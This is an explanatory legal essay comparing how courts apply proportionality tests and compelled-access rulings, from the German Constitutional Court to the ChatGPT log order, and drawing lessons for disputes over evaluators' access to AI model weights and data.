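Legal researchers have read large numbers of rulings and recorded the step at which each measure failed. They found that the deciding step differs from country to country, and that judges who balance are more cautious than critics expect. Those critics often fear that judges will use balancing to overrule anyone they disagree with.

### Where measures fail in different countries

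The widest comparison is in *Proportionality in action*, a 2020 book on the highest courts of Germany, Canada, South Africa, Israel, Poland and India. For each country, a constitutional scholar analysed a large sample of rulings using a coding scheme designed to make the results comparable.

In Germany, the "vast majority of failures" occur at the balancing step, according to *Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2020). When a measure fails at an earlier step, which is rare, the court still goes on to balance in half of the cases.

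Canadian judges apply the test differently. *Proportionality Analysis by the Canadian Supreme Court* (2020) reports that measures fail most often at the necessity step, which Canadians call minimal impairment, and that half of the time the court doesn't go on to balancing. Measures fail at the first two steps more often than most lawyers think, but when they do, the court almost always continues to minimal impairment and finds a second failure there.

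*Proportionality Analysis by the Israeli Supreme Court* (2020) reports that measures that fail the test there overwhelmingly do so before the last step, balancing, and especially at necessity. It also reports that the court usually finds disproportionate harm in addition to the earlier flaw. The famous separation fence case is less typical, because the route passed the necessity step and failed at balancing. *Proportionality Analysis by the South African Constitutional Court* (2020) reports that measures there also fail surprisingly often at the early steps, but that the judges generally go on to balance.

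It therefore seems that a company challenging an intrusive measure in Canada or Israel should propose a specific milder alternative. In Germany it should show that the burden is too heavy for what the measure achieves, though in practice these are often the same argument.

### Balancing inside the necessity step

A German case from 2007 shows how the same argument can fall under either step. A new law required people who trim and care for horses' hooves to qualify as farriers, who also know how to shoe horses and use a wider range of techniques. The Federal Constitutional Court thought theoretical knowledge of the other techniques was enough, since a hoof carer could always refer a horse to a farrier.

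The court had found a milder rule that would work nearly as well, but the law still passed the necessity step. German judges apply that step strictly, and they couldn't rule out that full training had some small extra benefit. The law failed at balancing, where the court found that the burden outweighed any such benefit. Under Canada's looser version of necessity, called minimal impairment, the same law could have failed at that earlier step.

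The looser version moves some of the balancing into the necessity step. Moore (2023) writes that almost no law could meet a strict minimal impairment standard, so Canadian courts sometimes relax it, though inconsistently from case to case. Under the looser version, judges decide how much lost effectiveness is acceptable without the open discussion of harms and benefits that the last step would require.

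*Verhältnismäßigkeit als Rationalitätskontrolle* (roughly, "proportionality as a check on rationality"; Petersen, 2015) discusses such implicit balancing in both German and Canadian rulings. None of these studies gives a percentage for it, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because judges who balance implicitly don't say they are doing so.

Courts also confuse the steps in the other direction, using balancing to decide cases that fit the necessity step. In 2008, the German court considered a transgender woman who had been married since 1952 and could change her legal sex only if she divorced. Petersen (2014), in *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment*, considers this a textbook case for the necessity step, yet the court decided it by balancing.

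Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020), in *Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice*, found that several of the six courts don't follow the steps in strict sequence and let what they learn at one step inform another. The researchers approve of this because they think it makes fuller use of the test. But it makes the counts harder to interpret, since the step at which a measure is recorded as failing may be only the heading under which the judges put their main objection. De Hert, in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, is more critical, arguing that judges like the academic versions of the test but don't comply with them.

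People who code rulings also disagree about the steps. For a newer German dataset, described in *Classifying proportionality* (2024), Lüders and Stohlmann had people with at least four semesters of legal training label every sentence of the legal reasoning in a sample of rulings. In the last and largest round, agreement was 0.81 for necessity, 0.71 for balancing, 0.67 for the aim and 0.58 for suitability, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are respectable, but even trained readers can't always tell which step a judge is applying. Lüders and Stohlmann note that earlier counts, including Petersen's, weren't checked by having several people code the same rulings, so nobody knows how much those results depend on who did the coding.

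Their data also show that the German court uses proportionality less often than the legal literature can suggest. They drew 300 rulings at random from those the court's two senates published between 1951 and 2021. Of the 245 that reached the merits, only 60 used proportionality. Many of the others presumably concerned matters such as the division of powers, for which the test is less useful.

### What judges do when they balance

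Petersen's earlier study is the most detailed on how one court's use of the test changed. He collected 238 rulings up to December 2012 in which the German court struck down legislation, leaving out subjects such as equality, taxation and the organisation of elections, where the test plays a smaller or different role. He recorded the arguments each ruling rested on, and counted a ruling as decided by balancing if it relied on proportionality but not on any of the first three steps.

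From 1951 to 1977, the court relied on balancing to strike down a law only four times. It did so four more times in 1978 and 1979. From 1978 to 2012, about a third of the rulings in the sample rested on balancing, more than on any other argument.

In the early years, the judges preferred arguments about facts and consistency. The Pharmacy judgment of 1958 called for careful balancing, but Petersen points out that the court decided it on other grounds. It reasoned that pharmacists wouldn't open a shop without expecting a profit, observed that Switzerland managed without a cap on pharmacies, and asked why doctors faced no similar limit. Later, the court struck down a ban on sending live animals by cash-on-delivery post. The legislature had wanted to spare the animals a long journey back if the buyer refused them. The court struck the ban down because very few parcels came back, and because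 it covered express deliveries while allowing slower ordinary ones.

The first law to fail at the balancing step, in 1962, applied shop closing hours to vending machines. The machines were profitable only if they ran day and night, and they did not threaten the shops. Petersen notes that little was at stake for the legislature in any of the four early cases.

Petersen's explanation is that a court has no police or budget of its own, so it depends on politicians to obey its rulings. If it strikes down a law because it weighs the interests differently from parliament, it looks political, and a young court can't risk that. By the late 1970s, the German court had enough public support to take the risk. Petersen concludes that judges need power before they can use balancing, and he rejects the critics' claim that balancing gives them power.

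This fits the dates, but one court's history can't rule out other explanations. Balancing could also have spread because law professors came to accept it, which Petersen expects to matter, or because the legislature got better at avoiding the factual mistakes that had led the court to strike down earlier laws. Petersen counted only laws that the court struck down, so his figures don't show how often a law survives balancing.

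The German court's balancing is also narrower than Alexy's formula suggests. More than 85% of the rulings in which it strikes down a law by balancing follow one or more of four patterns:

- The court accepts the aim but makes the state or someone else pay. For example, a publisher of expensive art books in small editions was entitled to compensation for the free copies it had to give to state libraries.
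- The measure pursues its aim inconsistently, which suggests that the stated aim isn't the real one.
- The measure covers more than the aim requires, as in the hoof-care case.
- The measure is generally acceptable but hits a small group unusually hard, so the court makes an exception for them.

None of these requires judges to decide whether, say, liberty is worth more than health. Rulings that directly weigh a law's aims against rights mostly concern criminal law, and they change the law at its margins without rejecting its main purpose.

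Petersen's 2017 book, *Proportionality and Judicial Activism*, extended the comparison to Canada and South Africa. He concludes that the test leaves judges considerable discretion, but that all three courts refrain from using it for activism because of institutional constraints. His 2015 study of the same courts covered Canadian rulings against legislation from the 1986 *Oakes* decision to June 2014, and South African ones up to the same month.

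This record counters the fear that judges will take over policy, but it doesn't make their decisions predictable. *Magnetism of Moral Reasoning*, an article on the same six countries as the 2020 book, argues that judges there keep returning to moral argument, which undermines attempts to make the test predictable by minimizing such argument. A restrained court can also uphold a measure that deserved to fail.

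### How EU judges review technical decisions

These studies cover national courts, mostly when they review legislation. A provider challenging an order for access to its model would go to the EU's General Court, with a possible appeal to the European Court of Justice. The order would be a technical decision by the European Commission, and EU judges have a fairly stable way of reviewing such decisions.

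Courts leave technical judgments largely to the regulator and look closely at how it reached them. The leading case, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), was about an electron microscope that a German university had imported from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty only if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent. The Commission decided that an equivalent existed, so the university had to pay the duty.

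The European Court of Justice ruled on the procedure and didn't compare the microscopes itself. It held that procedural protections become even more important when an authority has room for technical judgment. The authority must examine all relevant aspects of the case "carefully and impartially", hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. Without these protections, a court can't check whether the facts on which the authority's judgment depends were present.

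The Commission had failed on all three counts. It had always followed the opinion of a group of experts, but nothing showed that these experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to explain its needs to the Commission, and the Commission's reasons had too little detail for anyone to check. The court declared the decision invalid without saying whether the other microscope was equivalent.

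In later judgments, courts examine the evidence more closely. In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Commission had blocked a maker of drinks cartons from buying a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it predicted that the company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the other market. The European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some latitude in making such predictions, but said judges must still check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", is complete, and supports the conclusion. The Commission lost because its evidence did not meet this standard.

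*Gauweiler* (C-62/14, 2015) shows how deferential the same approach can be. During the euro crisis, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it was ready to buy the government bonds of countries in difficulty. Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others argued that this exceeded its powers. The European Court of Justice gave the ECB broad discretion because it had to make technical choices and complex forecasts. Economists disagreed with the ECB's analysis, but that didn't make it a manifest error. The judges could require only that the bank use its expertise "with all care and accuracy", give reasons and avoid obviously disproportionate harm, and they found that it had.

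### The dispute over the ECB's bond purchases

Five years later, the German Federal Constitutional Court openly rejected this kind of review. In March 2015, the ECB and the national central banks had begun buying public-sector bonds because prices in the euro area had been falling slightly and the ECB wanted inflation back at just under 2%. By late 2019, the banks had bought more than €2 trillion worth. A group of Germans, including the businessman Heinrich Weiss, complained that the ECB was making economic policy, which the EU treaties mostly leave to the member states. The German court shared some of their doubts and asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling.

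In *Weiss* (C-493/17, December 2018), the European Court of Justice upheld the programme. It classified the purchases as monetary policy because of their aim and the instruments the ECB used, and held that even foreseen effects on the wider economy didn't change this. It then applied the proportionality test, looking for manifest errors. The court accepted that buying bonds could plausibly raise inflation and that milder measures had not been enough. It noted that the programme was temporary, limited the share of any one bond issue that the central banks could hold, and included safeguards against losses for them. It concluded that the ECB had weighed the interests well enough to avoid manifestly disproportionate harm.

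On 5 May 2020, the German court held that this review was "not comprehensible" and didn't bind it. It also held that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing to show that the programme was proportionate. This was the first time the German court had declared that EU acts went beyond the powers the member states had given the EU, as Höpner notes in *Proportionality and Karlsruhe's Ultra Vires Verdict*.

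The courts agreed on the names of the steps and disagreed about three other things:

| Question | European Court of Justice, 2018 | German court, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the test for? | Limiting how the ECB uses a power it clearly has | Also deciding whether the ECB has the power at all |
| Which effects count? | Mainly the effect on inflation and the risk of losses for central banks | Also the effects on savers, pensions, house prices, public debt and companies that would otherwise fail |
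| What must the ECB show? | That it made no manifest error, with reasons that could include press releases and public statements | That it had identified the wider effects and weighed them against its aim |

The first disagreement explains the others. If an aim is enough to make a measure monetary policy, almost any bond purchase qualifies as long as the ECB says it is about inflation. The German court wanted the proportionality test to prevent this, which it can't do if judges ignore the effects on economic policy. The usual objection is that weighing harms and benefits is a poor way to decide who has the power to act, because a measure can be well balanced and still fall within someone else's powers. A central bank can also hardly change interest rates without affecting savers and house prices.

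The German court objected that it could not see whether the ECB had weighed the programme's harm against its benefit, but it did not itself find that the harm was greater. The court barred Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, from taking part in the programme after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision explaining why the programme was proportionate.

Three days later, the European Court of Justice replied in a press release that only it could declare an act of an EU institution contrary to EU law. The practical problem was soon resolved. In June, the ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases and published an account of the discussion. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In early July, the parliament declared that the account and documents satisfied the judgment, and the Bundesbank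 kept buying throughout.

Some of the complainants asked the German court to enforce its judgment properly, but it refused in April 2021. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to avoid a repeat. Neither court withdrew its view, and Höpner writes that the stalemate revived proposals for a special appeal court with the final say in such conflicts.

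### What this suggests for access to AI models

No court has yet ruled on a Commission order for access to an AI model, so the following predictions are inferences from cases about other subjects. They assume judges will treat the choice of evaluation methods as a technical question.

| The provider's complaint | Likely chance of success | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The order demands the weights and gives only "systemic risk" as the reason | High | *Technische Universität München* |
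| The Commission never considered a specific alternative that the provider had offered | Good | *Technische Universität München* |
| The experts who advised on the access didn't know the relevant techniques | Good | *Technische Universität München* |
| The order depends on a factual mistake, for example about what the provider's interface can do | Good | *Tetra Laval* |
| The activations will reveal less than the Commission expects | Low if researchers disagree | *Gauweiler* |
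| The risk of theft outweighs the benefit | Low if the Commission considered the risk and limited it | *Weiss* |

A provider would therefore do best to propose a detailed alternative in writing before the Commission decides. For example, it could describe a secure workspace, list the experiments that evaluators could run there, and explain what extra risk a copy of the weights would create. The Commission could still reject the proposal, but it would need to say why, and the judges could check its reasons against the evidence. They would have much less to check if the provider said only that weights are sensitive.

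The provider's right to a hearing is less certain. The microscope decision settled what the university had to pay, whereas an order for access is an early step in an investigation, and the provider can comment on any findings later. But later comments can't undo a leak, so there is a decent argument for hearing the provider first when the order covers the weights.

The Commission lost both of the cases above that concerned its decisions about a single importer or company, while the ECB won both of its cases before the European Court of Justice, which concerned programmes for the whole euro area. These few well-known cases aren't a representative sample. Still, it would make sense for judges to look more closely at an access order than at monetary policy, because the order affects one company and they can follow its reasoning without forecasting an economy. Annulling the order also wouldn't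 overrule a parliament, which is when Petersen expects courts to be most reluctant to balance.

If EU judges did balance, the German patterns suggest what might persuade them. They would be unlikely to hold that secrecy outweighs safety. They might object if the Commission demanded a copy of the weights from one provider after accepting a guarded interface from another with a similar model, or if it asked for all the training data to measure a model's hacking ability. A start-up with eight engineers might also win more time or a smaller request. In a case like this, though, EU judges can only annul an order or a separable part of it, so the Commission would have to write any milder order itself.

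The bond dispute also shows that winning in court may change little. The ECB answered the German court with an explanation and kept the programme. If a provider wins because the Commission gave poor reasons, the Commission can issue the same demand again with better ones, perhaps within a few months. That delay may still help a provider that is about to replace the model, and officials who have to justify each item in the demand may drop one they can't defend.

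The Commission can protect itself with little effort by recording how it weighed the access it requires, as the German court asked the ECB to do for its own measures. The Implementing Regulation has no balancing step for access, and under *Weiss* the European Court of Justice might accept a fairly thin record of any weighing. But a one-page record of the main risks of the access, the safeguards against them and the reasons milder access wouldn't be enough would answer most of the complaints that are likely to succeed.

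## Court rulings on compelled access to company and AI data

The rulings closest to a dispute over model access concern a cement producer's records, Facebook's internal emails, a credit agency's scoring method and 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In each case the company said that a demand for information went too far, and it usually offered a less intrusive alternative. The courts' responses to those offers are the most useful guide for a provider and an evaluator who disagree about access.

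### A questionnaire without a clear purpose

The EU's General Court considered a demand that the European Commission made in March 2011 while investigating a suspected cartel in the cement industry. The European Court of Justice then considered it on appeal in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016).

The Commission began inspecting cement companies in November 2008 and sent HeidelbergCement, a German producer, three requests for information. It then ordered the company to complete a 94-page questionnaire about its transactions in 12 member states over ten years. Most of the answers were due in 12 weeks. HeidelbergCement asked for another 18 weeks, and the Commission refused, although it said it might extend the deadline for particular questions.

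The Commission explained the purpose of its request for information in two short paragraphs. It was looking into restrictions on trade, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products. The General Court criticised this explanation as very general but accepted it.

The European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information. It reasoned that information can be necessary only for a purpose, so if the purpose is vague, neither the company nor a judge can check whether the information is necessary. The court was stricter than it would have been at the start of an investigation, because after more than two years the Commission knew enough to describe its suspicions more precisely.

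HeidelbergCement had also argued that the demand was unnecessary and disproportionate, but the higher court didn't need to decide either point. The Commission lost on the first step of the proportionality test, or even before it, because it hadn't stated a testable aim.

Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016), a law firm's briefing, interprets the ruling as requiring the Commission to explain more as its request becomes more burdensome. This resembles balancing, except that the burden is weighed against the quality of the explanation, not the benefit of the request. On that reading, one sentence might justify a week of ordinary API access, while a demand for the model's weights would require an explanation of the suspected danger and what the weights could reveal about it.

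The ruling should apply fairly directly to AI models, because Article 92 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request and the reasons for it. But the ruling was of little use to HeidelbergCement, because it came five years after the demand and the Commission had closed the cement investigation the previous summer.

### Everyday search terms

The Commission was more careful when it investigated how Facebook used data. It ordered the company (now Meta) to hand over internal documents that contained certain search terms. The final version of the order, from May 2020, covered three people's documents over about seven years, and failure to comply could cost the company €8 million a day. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations* (2023), the resulting judgment was the EU courts'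 first on a request of this kind.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), Meta called the Commission's demand a fishing expedition. Several of the search terms were everyday phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "not good for us". The Commission could trace each of these phrases to a particular email. "Big question", for example, came from a message about denying certain companies access to Facebook's programming interfaces. The General Court of the European Union upheld every term that Meta had challenged in time.

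The judges asked only whether the Commission "could reasonably suppose" that the documents might help it establish an infringement. They accepted that a search would also produce many irrelevant documents, since nobody can know what a search will find before running it. EU judges call this requirement necessity, but it's closer to the four-step test's suitability step, because it concerns whether the information may help, not whether a milder measure would do.

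Under this standard, the Commission could demand a model's activations without proving that they contain signs of deception. It would need a reason to look, and an incident involving the model or a published experiment on a similar one would probably be enough.

Meta also treated some search terms as examples of a general problem and named others only in its second written submission. The General Court refused to assess the list as a whole. It examined the terms Meta had specifically challenged in its application, rejected the later objections as too late, and presumed the rest lawful. An AI provider that objects to "excessive access" in general could therefore lose on every item, including ones it might have defeated. It should separately challenge the demands for a copy of the weights, for the training data and for a ban on logging in its first submission.

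The judges also read the Commission's reasons narrowly. Meta had complained that the suspected practices listed in the decision might be only examples, which would let the Commission investigate anything. The court rejected this argument, holding that the list was exhaustive, which set clearer limits on the investigation.

### The virtual data room

Some documents that matched the search terms had nothing to do with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal information. On the day it adopted the order, the Commission proposed a separate procedure for these documents, but the two sides hadn't agreed on the details when Meta went to court on 15 July 2020.

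Nine days later, the General Court's president suspended the whole order. In October he replaced this with a narrower suspension that covered only the sensitive private documents, and only until a virtual data room was in place. A company can therefore get a suspension quickly, and a provider facing a demand for its weights has good reason to request one immediately.

The virtual data room worked as follows:

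1. Meta identified the sensitive private documents and delivered them separately, with names removed if it wished.
2. As few members of the investigation team as possible examined them, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present.
3. The lawyers could comment before the team placed any document on the case file.
4. If the two sides still disagreed, Meta could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide.

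The final decision therefore stayed within the Commission, but with someone senior to the investigators. The safeguards limited how many people saw the documents and what they could keep, but didn't reduce what the investigators could learn.

Meta proposed three less intrusive arrangements: its own lawyers could decide which documents were relevant, it could give the Commission a list describing the sensitive documents instead of the documents themselves, or the Commission could first get consent from the people concerned.

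The court rejected the proposal about lawyers because the company might leave out documents the Commission would consider relevant, and nobody could check. It held that the law did not require consent. It said little about the list beyond repeating that the data room was not excessive.

The objection to letting Meta select the evidence also applies to a provider that wants to run an evaluator's tests itself and send back the results it considers interesting. Even an honest provider may overlook something, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing. Letting the evaluator run the tests in a guarded room avoids this problem.

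Protection in the Meta case was narrow. Meta argued that eight documents mixed business with sensitive information and should also have gone through the data room. One was an email about a colleague's problems raising teenagers. The court found Meta hadn't shown that the email contained data in the specially protected categories, such as health or political opinions, so the Commission could obtain it in the ordinary way.

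Meta complained that the Commission had never balanced the investigation against people's privacy. The General Court found evidence of balancing in how the request had changed. The first version covered the documents of 58 people, and the Commission reduced this to three after discussions with Meta.

This is a low standard, and it encourages authorities to demand too much at first. An authority that cuts back an excessive demand will have better evidence that it weighed the competing interests than one that asks for the right amount at the start. If judges review an order for model access, they should ask why the remaining access is worth its risks, as well as how much the Commission gave up.

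Meta appealed, arguing in one of the two related cases that the broad search terms were bound to produce mostly irrelevant documents and that the court should have assessed necessity as a whole (grounds of appeal, published by EUR-Lex). At the hearing in November 2025, Meta accused the investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, 2025, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*).

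In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the European Court of Justice), recommended that the court dismiss both of Meta's appeals. He thought that necessity and proportionality can't depend on quantities alone, and that the Commission has some freedom to choose its investigation techniques, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he gave it.

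### A trade secret in a credit score

Trade secrets were the main issue in a case that began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

EU data protection law gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her also seemed to be wrong, because it showed her as having very good credit.

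An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check that the information was accurate.

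In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either.

Whether a kind of access is suitable depends on who receives it and on the question they are trying to answer. The agency's formula may be its most valuable secret, but on its own it wouldn't explain the decision to a customer. An expert testing the scoring system for discrimination might find the same formula very useful. Similarly, an evaluator with no experience of studying activations has a weaker case for getting them than one who has published work on the subject.

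A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which "must balance the rights and interests at issue", according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The authority or court decides how much the person requesting access may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. EU law doesn't allow such a rule, according to Lawyers Week's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

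When a company claims secrecy, the dispute therefore goes to a neutral authority or court, which under the ruling does the balancing. The company can't decide for itself what is secret, but the claimant doesn't automatically get to see the disputed material either. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority or court.

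A provider and an evaluator could agree on a similar procedure. If they disagreed about access to the system prompt, for example, a neutral expert could read it and release all of it, a redacted version or a summary. This would be harder for activations, because the expert would have to run experiments to judge their value and might end up doing much of the evaluation.

### Proportionality in American lawsuits

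In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other before the trial, in a process called discovery. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this to information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the relevant information
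- each side's resources
- how important the evidence is for resolving the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

Relevance plays roughly the same role as suitability, and the last factor is a form of balancing. But judges consider the factors together, so a request can be weak on one and still succeed. Under the European test, a measure that fails any of the four steps is unlawful.

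The factor about access to information would favour an external evaluator, because only the provider can study the model's internals freely.

Rule 26 has no general necessity step. The closest equivalent is a separate rule that limits discovery when the evidence is available from a less burdensome, cheaper or more convenient source. For example, it prevents a party from demanding a company's private copy of a report that is in a public library. But when only the company has the evidence, the rule doesn't require a judge to look for the least intrusive way of getting it.

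### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI for training its models on their work, and their lawyers needed to search the training data for that work. In a California lawsuit brought by a group of authors, the parties agreed in 2024 that the lawyers would inspect the data at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, on a secured computer without an internet connection. The lawyers could take notes but not copy the data.

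In the newspapers' case in New York, OpenAI set up virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the lawyers reported that they had spent more than 150 hours searching that month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original folders and file names. Without these, the lawyers couldn't reliably use the material to show where the newspapers' articles appeared, and they had to redo part of the work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested.

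These arrangements show that even a company's opponents can examine training data without taking a copy. They are weaker evidence of what a court would order, because they came from agreements between the parties, not from a finding that a copy would have been disproportionate.

The erasure also shows that an evaluator working on a provider's machines can lose work through the provider's mistake, which could make this kind of access much less informative. A provider that offers a secure workspace as a milder alternative to a copy should therefore let the evaluator keep backups of its own programs and results, perhaps with a neutral party.

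### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to see what ChatGPT tells its users. They first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI would remove identifying details.

OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes these conversations as "cherry-picked".

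In November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who often handles disputes over evidence), ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI hadn't explained why users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted the use of the logs. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she then refused to reconsider.

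OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he considered three safeguards sufficient in this lawsuit: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. He also distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI lawfully held the logs.

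Judge Stein reviewed the earlier rulings only for error and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. His decision therefore shows that a judge may order the whole sample, though another judge might reasonably have ordered less.

### Why the least burdensome route isn't the same as necessity

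OpenAI argued that the court should have adopted its less burdensome method. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Judge Stein rejected the idea that a court must order the least burdensome discovery. The AI Report instead attributes the point to Judge Wang, who it says found no case law requiring this.

Rejecting a duty to choose the least burdensome discovery does not mean rejecting the necessity step, which considers a milder measure only if it would work equally well. The duty has no such condition, so it would require a judge to accept a less burdensome method even if it revealed much less.

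OpenAI's method would probably have revealed less. Suppose the newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and a search of all 20 million conversations found 2,000 examples, or one in every 10,000 conversations. If OpenAI had done the search and handed over 1,200 examples, the newspapers couldn't have known that its search had missed 800, perhaps because ChatGPT had changed a few words in each.

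Conversations that don't contain the newspapers' articles were also relevant. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission, and how people ordinarily use ChatGPT may affect whether it applies. A search for the articles would have missed those conversations, so the order for the whole sample could have passed even a strict necessity step.

The necessity step and the American approach could give different results if a less intrusive method were just as informative. Suppose OpenAI had offered to let the newspapers search all 20 million conversations on a secure machine, with the same tools and no time limit. If a court applying the necessity step agreed that this was as informative as a copy, it would have to refuse the copy. An American judge could consider the secure machine when weighing burden against benefit, but wouldn't have to choose it just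 because it was less intrusive.

An evaluator and a provider who borrow the proportionality standard from American discovery rules should therefore add the missing condition that access be no more intrusive than the evaluation requires. If they agree only that access must be "proportional to the needs of the evaluation", the evaluator could insist on a copy of the weights even though a guarded interface would support the same experiments.

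### Researchers' requests under the Digital Services Act

The closest legal parallel to an external evaluator's request for access is in legislation. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets independent researchers obtain data that the largest platforms and search engines don't publish. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against those risks.

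The researchers apply to a public authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, rather than negotiating with the platform. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to send the platform a request. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The access must also be necessary for the research and proportionate to its purposes.

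The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would be enough for the research. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

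A platform therefore can't simply reply that its data is sensitive. If AI providers had to follow the same procedure, a provider that objected to sharing a copy of its weights would have to offer a specific alternative, such as an interface to the activations, and someone else would decide whether that was enough. This is fairer than letting the provider decide and probably faster than a lawsuit, though the coordinator's initial assessment adds time.

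Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050, which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the details. The coordinator specifies how the researchers will get access. For sensitive data, this can mean a secure environment they can't remove the data from. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data that researchers can request.

A similar overview would help evaluators of AI models, who can't ask for an incident log or a list of earlier model versions if they don't know the provider has one. A provider could publish the overview without revealing the contents of any item in it.

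But Article 40 doesn't give researchers access to AI models as such, and the AI Act has no equivalent procedure. Article 40's requirement of commercial independence would also exclude many current evaluators, since some are companies and providers often pay for their work.

### The cases compared

| Ruling or rule | What someone demanded | What the company offered | Result | Step that mattered most |
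|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeidelbergCement, 2016 | Answers to a 94-page questionnaire | To answer, but with 18 more weeks | Demand annulled | Legitimate aim, which was too vague to test |
| Meta, 2023 | Three people's documents that matched search terms | To have its own lawyers select the relevant ones | Demand upheld, with a data room for sensitive private documents | Suitability and necessity; balancing was brief |
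| Dun & Bradstreet, 2025 | An explanation of a credit score | The little it had already explained | A court or authority sees the claimed secret and decides | Balancing, which the ruling leaves to others |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 20 million conversations without identifying details | Only the conversations that its own search found | Demand upheld in full | Relevance and burden, considered together |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data for research on systemic risks | An alternative, which the law requires if it objects | A public authority decides | Necessity and proportionality, before access begins |

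In both the Meta and OpenAI cases, the company lost when it proposed an alternative that would have let it choose the evidence. Both courts were much more open to safeguards that left the evidence intact, such as a supervised room or removing names.

These are only a few cases from different areas of law. They also overrepresent disputes that the parties couldn't settle, so they are weak evidence of how often companies and authorities agree on a reasonable compromise, as OpenAI and the newspapers did over the size of the sample.

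### From documents to weights

Under the Meta ruling, the Commission may demand more documents than it needs because the excess usually does limited harm. Investigators can ignore an irrelevant email, and the company can ask for it back. Getting back a copy of a model's weights protects the provider only if nobody has copied them again in the meantime. Judges should therefore be less willing to let the Commission collect weights before it knows whether it needs them.

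The compromises over quantity don't carry over to model weights either. A sample of 20 million conversations is enough to answer most questions about a much larger collection, and searching three people's emails instead of 58 people's still produces useful evidence. But half of a model's weights wouldn't normally run as a model, so a compromise over weights has to limit something else, such as where the evaluator works with them, for how long and under whose supervision.

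Activations, logs and training data are more like the evidence in these cases. An evaluator could study the activations from one layer on a few thousand inputs, or search a random sample of the training data. If the results were suspicious, it could ask for more. Sampling works less well for rare problems, since a sample of the training data could easily miss the few documents from which a model learned something dangerous.

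The privacy reasoning in the OpenAI case also applies only partly to evaluator access. It best fits requests for conversations with the model being evaluated. Most people whose writing is in training data didn't submit it to an AI company, so an evaluator requesting that data can't rely on voluntary submission.

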